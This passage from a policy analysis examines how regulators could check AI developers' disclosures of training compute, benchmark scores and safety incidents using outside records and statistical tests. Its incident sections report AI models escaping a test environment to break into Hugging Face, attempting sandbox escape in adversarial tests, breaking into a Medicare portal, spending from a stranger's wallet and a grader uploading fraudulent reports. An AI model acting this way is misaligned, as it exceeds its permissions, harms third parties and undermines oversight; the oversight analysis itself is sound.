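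| Developer | The model's size, its training data and the software's efficiency | Utilisation and the final total |

Suppose each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The 50,000 chips would use about 150 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. If the developer explains its low utilisation by saying that the chips stood idle for a third of the time, its electricity bill should be for much less. If the bill is for 150 gigawatt-hours, the chips were busy, and the developer needs another explanation.

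Reported compute may be lower than electricity use suggests for a legitimate reason. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result, and the Commission's rules do not count the repeats. Electricity records can disprove a claim that the chips were idle, but they cannot establish how much countable compute the chips performed.

Economists have already used records from both sides of a trade to find false reports. A 2004 paper by Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to mainland China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. Importers had a reason to understate the value of their goods because China taxed imports, but exporters had no such reason because Hong Kong did not tax exports.

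The two sets of records would have differed even if everyone had been honest, because of shipping costs, delays and goods passing through Hong Kong from elsewhere. Fisman and Wei therefore looked for evasion by checking whether the gap was larger for products with higher taxes, and found that each additional percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3% larger. An error that affects every product equally cannot produce this pattern, so the method is much more robust than looking at a single discrepancy.

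For compute, the gap would be the logarithm of the cloud provider's estimate minus the logarithm of the developer's figure. In the example, this is ln(1.36 × 10^26) − ln(9.0 × 10^25) = 0.41. An analyst would check whether these gaps are larger for models close to a threshold, where a lower figure benefits the developer more. If cloud providers overestimated everyone's utilisation by 20%, every gap would rise by the same amount, so the comparison would still be valid. However, a regulator may have only a few dozen models to compare, whereas Fisman and Wei had data on more than a thousand kinds of product.

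They also found larger gaps where similar products had lower taxes, which suggests that importers mislabelled highly taxed goods as those products. Developers could similarly mislabel part of a training run as exploratory research or evaluation, which the EU total leaves out. Total chip-hours would still match the cloud provider's records. To detect this, a regulator would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how long they ran.

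### Proposals for reports by cloud providers and chip sellers

Cloud providers already collect much of this information for billing. Erben and colleagues describe how regulators could require them to report which customers had tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network, and for how long. Such a setup is a strong sign of a large training run. The records would mostly give an upper limit on the compute used for the run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for other work.

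A developer could also split its training between providers. If it ran the example run on 30,000 chips at one company and 20,000 at another, the first would see about 8.2 × 10^25 operations and the second 5.4 × 10^25. Neither would see a run above 10^26, so the regulator would have to add the two companies' figures together.

Erben and colleagues also discuss making cloud providers verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks must, and making chip sellers disclose large sales. The United States had rules of this kind until January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to report computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, which would take 100,000 of the chips in the example.

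The main obstacle for the EU is jurisdiction. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need to secure foreign governments' cooperation or enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to support their filings. That would help honest developers clear themselves, and if most developers agreed to take part, a refusal would be informative.

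### Checking that declarations are accurate and complete

Baker and colleagues studied how countries could verify one another's compliance with an AI agreement, but much of their framework also applies to a national regulator. They distinguish between checking that declarations describe training runs accurately and checking that the declarations are complete, meaning that they omit neither a large run on known chips nor a hidden data centre. The system is only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose whichever is easiest to evade.

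To find undeclared runs on known chips, they propose compute accounting, which compares the time the chips were active with the time needed for the declared work:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

In the example, 50,000 chips running for 2,160 hours supply 108 million chip-hours. At an assumed utilisation of 35%, the declared 9 × 10^25 operations account for 71 million of them. The developer would have to explain the other 37 million.

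The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high one, because a developer that runs its chips more efficiently than the regulator expects could hide the extra work. But this may make honest, less efficient developers appear to be cheating. If the regulator assumes 50%, a developer that truthfully declares 1.4 × 10^26 operations at 35% utilisation accounts for only about 76 million chip-hours, leaving 32 million unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what developers achieve in practice, or helping less efficient developers to catch up. Regulators could also check whether the chips' power use over time fits the declared work.

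Most of the equipment needed to check compute disclosures securely does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, because large AI projects involve hundreds of people who might notice a false declaration. In a cartel of developers, each additional member would add potential witnesses.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that certifies how the chip was used. The processors could jointly confirm that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations without revealing the exact total. If the hardware were secure, this would be a better check than any statistical test, and would make collusion over the total pointless. However, regulators would receive only yes-or-no answers,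 so they would have no figures to screen if someone defeated the hardware.

### Links between the record keepers

Records kept by both parties to a transaction are useful only if the second party would not join in the lie. Fisman and Wei's exporters had no tax to avoid, but several companies that keep records of AI training have a stake in the developers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three are cloud providers that also build their own models. Google also designs its own chips, so it is the chip designer, data-centre owner, cloud provider and developer for many of its models.

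Erben and colleagues acknowledge that cloud records are less valuable when the developer and the provider are closely integrated. Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern about chip sellers, which might misstate a chip's peak speed to help a customer, especially one from the same country. They suggest that inspectors estimate the speed themselves by comparing the chip with known ones or by scanning its circuits.

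Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has misreported its compute, and that an honest developer's figure matches the cloud provider's records 90% of the time. If the provider is independent, its records would match a false figure only 10% of the time, so a match lowers the chance of misreporting to about 1%. If the provider has a stake in the developer and covers for it often enough that a false figure matches 60% of the time, a match lowers the chance only to about 7%.

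A mismatch between linked companies is still worth investigating, since they had every opportunity to agree on a figure. A false figure would also be hard to cover up, because a cloud provider uses the same billing records for its accounts and taxes, and would have to falsify those too or keep two sets of records. A developer that is part of the same company as its cloud provider may have no invoice. For these developers, electricity records from an outside supplier are the best of the five sources, though some data centres now generate their own power.

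### Smuggled chips

Regulators could also compare the total number of chips that sellers have shipped with the number that data centres declare. A large shortfall in the declared number would suggest a hidden cluster. Smuggling makes this comparison much harder, because smuggled chips disappear from the records and are then used elsewhere by unknown owners.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished machines to data centres and cloud providers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Huang said the smuggling happened "somewhere down the road", at the level of "our customers' customers' customer", which is well beyond the sales that Nvidia's own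 records cover.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, after some of Nvidia's shipment inspections were blocked. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the US Justice Department is investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

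A developer can hide its use of a chip without smuggling it. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In such cases, the seller's and the data-centre owner's records may both be correct, and only the cloud provider's customer list would identify the developer.

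A small error in the totals can hide a very large training run. Suppose sellers have shipped a million chips and data centres declare 940,000. If broken chips, spare stock and deliveries in transit normally account for between 3% and 8% of shipments, the 6% shortfall would look normal. But the difference between 3% and 8% is 50,000 chips, enough for the entire run in the earlier example.

Better tracking would narrow that range. Nvidia plans to introduce tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, and Congress is considering two bills that would tighten controls on chip exports. Data from software run by Nvidia would still come from an interested party. At a hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of misleading the public to protect sales, and cited his earlier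 claims that Nvidia tracked every chip.

### Bunching below a threshold

If developers understate their compute to escape a rule, their reported totals should bunch just below the threshold, much as some Libor quotes did at the cut-off for the average. An analyst can compare the number of totals in a narrow range below the threshold with the number expected there without the rule.

Suppose that ten new models have totals between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, and that without the threshold they would be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The strip from 8 × 10^25 to 10^26 covers 16% of that range, so one or two models should fall in it. Four or more would fall there by chance about 6% of the time, so a test at the 5% significance level would need five, or half of all the models, to raise a flag. With 100 models, 23 would be enough. For his Libor test, Youle had several years of daily figures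 from each bank.

The analyst also has to guess what the distribution would have looked like without the rule. Real totals are unlikely to be spread evenly, because developers tend to buy the same new chips at about the same time and build clusters of similar sizes.

California and New York do not collect compute totals on either side of their 10^26 threshold. The EU's filings cover both sides of it, so the European Commission is better placed than the two states to look for bunching there. At the EU's own threshold of 10^25, the Commission automatically receives only the figures above the line and would have to request the rest.

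Even clear bunching would not prove that anyone had lied. A developer may legally train a slightly smaller model to avoid the extra duties, or may honestly prefer a method that gives a low estimate. If a model's true total is 1.2 × 10^25, a developer that estimates 9.5 × 10^24 is still within the EU's 30% margin and has no duty to notify. Because developers share the incentive to avoid these duties, bunching is even weaker evidence of an agreement than of false reporting.

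Stricter rules would increase the incentive to bunch, because developers have much more to gain from evading a ban than from avoiding paperwork. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals with thresholds as low as 10^21 operations, including one proposal that would prohibit training above 2.5 × 10^25.

For now, a regulator can learn more by individually examining the few models near the threshold. If a developer reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission can ask for the model's training time and energy use, and check them against the electricity bill and the cloud provider's invoices.

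## Disclosures of benchmark scores

Anyone with access to a model can check a reported benchmark score by running the test again. Cloud providers and power companies keep records that can expose a false compute total, but they have no such records for benchmark scores.

A test for low dispersion is seldom useful here because developers score different models. If five developers report 71%, 78%, 84%, 88% and 93%, the spread mostly reflects how good the models are, and nobody knows in advance how wide it should be if all five report honestly. A narrow spread is not suspicious either, because scores cluster just below 100% once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly. Five scores between 95% and 97% may only mean that the benchmark has become too easy.

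It is more useful to compare a developer's score for a model with an outsider's score for the same model. The model's ability is the same in both, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

### How often anyone repeats a score

Outsiders have repeated very few benchmark scores under documented conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited the public record of AI evaluations as of June 2026. Its database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results from 30 organisations, including leaderboards and model developers. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party, which leaves about 900 for which an analyst could compare scores from different parties.

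| What the audit measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Pairings scored by one party only | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Results that lack at least one basic setting | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Basic settings supplied by developers, where both sides reported | 0.0% |
| Basic settings supplied by outsiders, where both sides reported | 16.6% |
| Pairings with several reporters whose scores diverged | 7.2% |
| Groups of scores from several organisations that diverged | 51.9% of 181 |

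Most results omitted the basic settings, with the maximum answer length missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, the researchers found neither the plan nor the limits of the test for any result. Documentation of the benchmarks themselves contained a median of 10.7% of the desired information.

Developers did worse than outsiders at reporting test settings on the 180 pairings that both had reported. The database may exaggerate this gap, since it collects results largely through automatic conversion and could miss a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card. But an analyst who relies on the public record usually cannot tell whether two scores were obtained under the same test conditions.

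Reuel and colleagues counted scores as divergent if they differed by more than 5% of the benchmark's scale, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two rows of the table suggest very different rates of divergence. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, 166 models had scores from at least two organisations, and only 6 of them diverged. If the 181 groups included all 166 models, only 15 groups would be left to account for the other 88 divergences, which is impossible. The 51.9% must therefore describe a narrower selection, and the rate for a typical pairing is probably much closer to 7.2%.

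Some of the disagreements are large. Three organisations reported scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same model. Reuel and colleagues also warn that their software can misidentify benchmarks and so create false disagreements.

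Exact agreement between reporters can be just as misleading. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, developers copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. In eight, developers reran the rival models under a single setup, and eight included any third-party evaluation. An analyst who treated each copied score as a new measurement would find that the reporters agreed exactly.

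### Why honest evaluators should agree closely

Suppose that a model answers 80% of a benchmark's 500 questions correctly. The textbook formula for the standard error of a percentage gives

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 1.8 points

Honest evaluators' scores would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points if each evaluator drew its own 500 questions at random from a large pool. But evaluators normally all use the same 500, so if those questions happen to suit the model, they raise every evaluator's score.

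To separate the two sources of error, let pⱼ be the chance that the model answers question j correctly on any one attempt. The textbook variance is the sum of two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) / n = (variance of pⱼ) / n + (average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)) / n

Here p̄ is the average of the pⱼ and n is the number of questions. The first part comes from the choice of questions, which the evaluators share, and the second comes from inconsistency in the model's answers, which differ from run to run.

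Suppose the model always gets 375 questions right, always gets 75 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 50 right. Its average is still 80%. The textbook variance is 3.2 squared points, of which 2.7 come from the choice of questions and only 0.5 from inconsistency. Any two evaluators' errors then have a correlation of 2.7 / 3.2 = 0.84.

| | Different questions for each evaluator | The same 500 questions |
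|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of evaluators' scores | 1.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Standard deviation of the difference between two scores | 2.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Chance that two honest scores differ by 3 points or more | 24% | 0.3% |

An analyst who uses the first column would flag about 66% of honest groups when testing five evaluators for low dispersion at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The same analyst would attribute a developer's 3-point lead over an outsider's score to chance, although chance would almost never produce that difference under identical conditions.

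The audit's fixed 5-point threshold does not adjust for the number of questions in a benchmark, a related weakness that Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. On a 30-question contest with the same mix, where the model has an even chance on three questions, two honest runs would differ by at least two questions, or 6.7 points, about 22% of the time. On 500 questions with the same mix, two honest runs would practically never differ by 5 points or more.

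The second column assumes that evaluators test under identical conditions, which they seldom do. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 were more than eight standard errors apart even by the textbook formula, so chance cannot explain the gap. Something in the test must have differed, such as how long the model could reason before answering.

### The average gap

The developer's score minus the outsider's, for developer i, has three parts:

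gᵢ = dᵢ + h + eᵢ

Here dᵢ is the developer's exaggeration, h is the effect of any difference in method that applies to every model the outsider tests, and eᵢ is noise. Suppose an outsider retests eight developers' models and finds that the developers' scores exceed its own by 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 points. The average gap is 3 points, with a standard error of 0.46. If all eight developers were honest and honest gaps centred on zero, an average this far from zero would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

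But honest gaps need not centre on zero, because h can be large. OpenAI explains in its guidance on third-party evaluations that the "harness", the software that surrounds a model during a test, can change how well the model uses tools or recovers from mistakes. An outsider who runs every model through one plain harness may underrate them all.

*dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a new family of language models, reports retests of four rival models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. All four scored lower than their developers had published, by 1.9, 13.4, 0.7 and 4.3 points. The paper attributes the gaps to using the same settings for every model instead of those each developer had released. On MMLU, a knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gaps were at most 2.3 points, and some retested scores were higher than the published ones and others lower. The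 researchers had an interest in the results because they were comparing the rivals with their own model.

Subtracting the average gap would remove h, but it would also remove any exaggeration the developers had agreed on, as the earlier proof about shifts showed. The analyst instead needs a control group, such as six open-weight models from university laboratories that nobody suspects, run through the same harness. If their developers' scores are also about 2.8 points too high, the eight suspects look ordinary. If the control gap is 0.5 points and the gaps vary as much as the suspects' do, the difference of 2.5 points is 3.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000. That would be good evidence that the suspects' scores are more generous than other developers', but it would not show that the suspects had agreed on anything.

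Developers and outsiders may also have tested different things under one name. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research group that built the collection, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and measured about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger setup, more computing time or a different subset of the problems. The lower figure is more credible because OpenAI had paid for the collection, so Epoch AI was publishing a result unwelcome to its own funder.

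A small gap between a developer's score and an outsider's does not clear the developer if the outsider has copied the developer's mistakes. Many evaluators use one language model to grade another's answers. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, such graders can favour longer answers or whichever answer they see first. If both sides use the same grader, its bias raises both scores and does not show up in the gap, just as two companies' reports can contain the same errors if both used the same AI model.

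### Gaps that share a sign

A simpler test counts how many gaps are positive, regardless of their size. If honest gaps were equally likely to be positive or negative, all eight developers would report higher scores than the outsider only one time in 256. One extreme gap, such as Dream-7B's 13.4 points on HumanEval, would distort an average but not this count.

The developers' shared incentive to look good is enough to invalidate the simple calculation. A developer may legitimately try several prompts and settings and publish the best result. Suppose each developer tries five equally reasonable setups and the outsider tries one. The outsider's result is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six, so the developer's best beats it five times in six. All eight developers would then have positive gaps about 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% under the simple calculation. If the choice of setup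 makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five will average 2.3 points above a typical one, even if no measurement is false.

If developers published the number of attempts, an analyst could allow for this. Few do, and developers' entries in the audit lack even basic settings, which suggests they are far from publishing attempt counts. An outsider could also try to get the best possible score from each model, although a developer usually knows better how to prompt its own.

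Leaked questions are a different kind of common cause. If a benchmark's questions and answers were online when the developers collected their training data, the models may remember the answers. Developers who gathered text from the same websites would all have inflated scores. An outsider who reused the leaked questions would get the same scores, so the gaps would be close to zero, but every gap would be positive if the outsider used new questions.

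*Large Language Models* describes this pattern on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. GPT-4o and several DeepSeek models did much worse on problems that appeared after the models' release or after the end of their training data. OpenAI and DeepSeek would both have had inflated scores on the older problems, even if they had never discussed it.

A drop on new problems could also mean that the new problems are harder. The analyst can check this by also testing a model whose training data extend past the date of the new problems. If the first model falls from 80% to 60% while the later model falls only from 82% to 78%, difficulty explains about 4 points of the first model's drop and leaked answers may explain the other 16. Sets of new problems are often small, so these estimates can be noisy.

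Some evaluators now keep their questions secret from developers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons administers privately, with reserve questions to swap in. It also cites three Google DeepMind researchers who describe a test in which Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Secret questions rule out a leak as the explanation for positive gaps, but they also prevent others from repeating the test, so readers have to trust the evaluator.

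### Benchmarks that every developer drops

Developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so they could agree to leave out one that makes them all look bad. Reuel and colleagues note that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which makes it very hard to define what counts as an omission. The analyst first needs a list of benchmarks that the developers could reasonably have reported, such as those that at least one of them published for its previous model.

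Suppose the list has 40 benchmarks and each of five developers leaves out 30% of them at random. The chance that all five omit a particular benchmark is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. The chance that all five share at least one omission across the 40 is about 9%, so a single shared omission is not remarkable unless the analyst named that benchmark in advance.

Developers can omit the same benchmark without coordinating, because a benchmark that is hard for one leading model is usually hard for the others, and each developer has its own reason to leave out a low score. If five developers each independently omit an embarrassing result 80% of the time, all five will omit it 33% of the time. Developers may also drop a benchmark because it has become too easy, contains wrong answers or costs a lot to run.

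Scores from outside evaluators can separate these explanations better than the omissions can. Suppose an evaluator tests all five models on the missing benchmark and finds that four do badly, but developer D's model is 15 points ahead of the rest. D had an incentive to publish its score, and by not doing so it passed up an advantage for no visible reason, a little like the Japanese builders who could have raised their bids without losing contracts. D might still have thought the benchmark flawed, or its own test might have gone worse than the evaluator's, so an analyst would want to see D do this several times.

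The timing test that cleared most pollsters in 2024 could in principle show whether developers drop a benchmark only after a rival has done so, but each developer releases only a few major models a year, so the dates would provide little evidence.

The audit also found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of agentic results and 12.5% of general benchmark results, but only 0.8% of safety benchmark results. A second measurement would help most for agentic scores, because they depend heavily on the harness.

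### How independent the outside evaluators are

All of these tests treat the outsider's score as an independent reference, but it is independent only if the developer does not control it. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models before release and on the developer's terms. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that it reported external testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI chose which findings to include.

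In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access much like that of its own risk-assessment staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

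Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. OpenAI named four assessors in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and two of them have described their terms in detail. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, does so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, does so in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also covers Apollo's terms.

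| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Like that of risk-assessment staff, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A narrow investigation | Needs approval |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and internal evaluations for six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions; no results about internal-only models |
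| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and staff for four months | OpenAI may request redactions; staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they may see anything further. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

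These limits matter less if readers can see them. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and Apollo Research may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. A developer's right to veto publication does more damage to the statistics. Suppose five evaluators find gaps of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, and the developers allow only those below 5 to be published. The published gaps will average 2 points instead of the true 4, and an analyst will have no sign that two are missing.

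Some evaluators also have financial ties to the developers they evaluate. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the costs of computing, equipment and workspace. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI and Anthropic also choose their evaluators, so even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to be lenient if it hopes for more work.

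METR also works with OpenAI, Google and Meta. Having one evaluator test every developer in the same way makes them easier to compare, but any error in its method would enter every gap with the same sign, which is the pattern the sign test flags. Evaluators' use of AI could add to this shared error. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes researchers, two of them from METR, who investigated an OpenAI security incident in the summer and had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the admission comes from the researchers' own report.

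Most of the embedded work concerns alignment and safeguards, so it will not supply many second scores for published benchmarks. It has already revealed one gap between a developer's public and private figures. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had read the private version of the same report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was true, and no comparison with other developers' disclosures could have revealed how close to two the figure was.

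## Disclosures of incidents

A developer can hide an incident by not reporting it, without inventing any figures, so the reports a regulator receives may all be true even when some are missing. To detect the missing reports, the regulator has to estimate how many it should have received, or look for incidents in records that the developers do not control.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The statute (text on CounselStack) requires only four items on the state's reporting form: the date, why the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's own internal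 use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

The office must review developers' reports. The office or the state's Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. From January 2027 the office must also produce an annual summary, containing only anonymised and aggregated information, for the legislature and the governor.

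Few events qualify as critical incidents. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), they include a theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert safety controls. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation and materially increases such a risk.

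An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how narrow California's reporting threshold is. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local (2026). Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. If no developer has had a qualifying incident, California has no incident reports that distinguish one developer from another. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

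New York's 72-hour reporting limit takes effect in January. The clock starts earlier than California's, as soon as a developer determines that an incident has occurred or, in the New York State Senate's text of the law, learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore cannot extend the deadline by prolonging its investigation. New York will also accept reports from the public and publish an annual summary, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Illinois will begin enforcing a similar law at the same time and will add independent audits, The Paypers reports.

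In the EU, developers of the largest models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice gives them 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A cybersecurity breach can qualify even if nobody is hurt, so the European Commission could receive reports of events that California's law doesn't cover. Developers' incident counts are therefore comparable only if they come from the same jurisdiction.

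### Comparing counts

Suppose a regulator oversees five developers whose models are used equally, and in one year it receives 20 incident reports, none of them from one of the developers. If all five have incidents at the same rate and report every one, each report is equally likely to come from any of them, so the chance that a particular developer sent none is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012.

However, the regulator noticed that developer only because its count was the lowest of five. Correcting for five comparisons raises the probability to about 0.06, just above the usual 5% threshold. The table shows how many reports the regulator needs for this test to be useful at a corrected threshold of 1% for each developer.

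| Total reports from five developers | Expected from each | Highest count that the test flags | Chance of flagging a developer that hides half its incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | None | 0% |
| 21 | 4.2 | 0 | 8% |
| 50 | 10 | 3 | 18% |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 44% |
| 200 | 40 | 26 | 83% |

The last column assumes that the other four developers report everything. If all five hide half of their incidents, the regulator receives 10 reports instead of 20, and each report is still equally likely to come from any of the five. The counts then have the same probabilities as those of five honest developers with half as many incidents, so the regulator cannot distinguish the two cases from the counts alone. For the same reason, no test on the figures alone can detect a shared shift.

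The calculation also assumes that each developer's models are used equally. If the silent developer accounts for only 10% of the industry's use, the chance that it has nothing to report is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, even before any correction. A regulator therefore needs a measure of exposure, such as the number of tasks each developer's agents carried out. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one adversarial test. At that rate, a developer that ran the test 10,000 times would log about 150 attempts, and one that ran it 100,000 times would log about 1,500, even if their models were equally safe.

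Incidents also come in clusters, because one badly secured test environment can produce several. If the 20 reports arose from only five separate faults, the chance that a particular developer had none of them is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so that developer's silence would be almost no evidence of misreporting.

### Hospitals that report too few side effects

Drug companies have compared counts in this way for years. A clinical trial usually runs at many hospitals or clinics, called sites. Each site must record its patients' adverse events, which are any medical problems that arise during the trial, whether or not the drug caused them. A site that records too few can make a drug look safer than it is.

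Some analysts use a simple cut-off. *A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring* describes flagging any site whose rate of serious adverse events deviates too far from the others, with half the median rate as the limit. The researchers call that limit arbitrary, and it works badly when counts are small. If honest sites average four events, about 9% will record fewer than two by chance.

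*An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting* tests a method that adjusts to each site's size. Suppose a site's ten patients have averaged one adverse event each by their sixth visit. The software draws ten patients at random from the whole trial, averages their events up to the same visit, and repeats this many times. If only 4 in 1,000 random groups average one event or fewer, the site's count is unusually low. Because the software draws whole patients, one person with a string of related problems does not distort the result the way clustered incidents distort the calculation for AI developers.

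Three drug companies independently evaluated the software, each with its own method. Together, their results showed that it could detect under-reporting sites adequately after about 30% of the planned study time, and more accurately than simpler rules. Merck, one of the three, found that it worked best in fields with many patients per trial, such as vaccines.

Merck also tried the software on sites with known breaches of the trial's rules on adverse events. At 30% of these sites, the average number of reported events was above the study average. The software cannot detect such sites, because it looks only for low counts. An AI developer with many incidents could likewise hide a large share of them and still report more than its competitors.

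Trials have advantages that AI regulators lack. All sites follow one protocol and recruit similar patients, and the sponsor knows how many patients each site has and how often they visited. A regulator with five developers cannot draw random groups from a large pool, and nobody yet publishes a comparable measure of exposure for AI.

Trial organisers can sometimes also check directly for unreported events. *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* notes that they can find unreported deaths through national registries. Its researchers were less sure that routine hospital data would reveal other serious events in time, and suggested regularly asking whether patients had been in hospital since their last visit.

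### How OpenAI's disclosures distort a comparison

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its models took actions the company had not authorised. Most date from May and June, and OpenAI took months to find them or make them public, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The table gives the dates for three cases.

| Case | When it happened | When OpenAI found it | When outsiders learned of it |
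|---|---|---|---|
| An agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| A model paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
| An automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |

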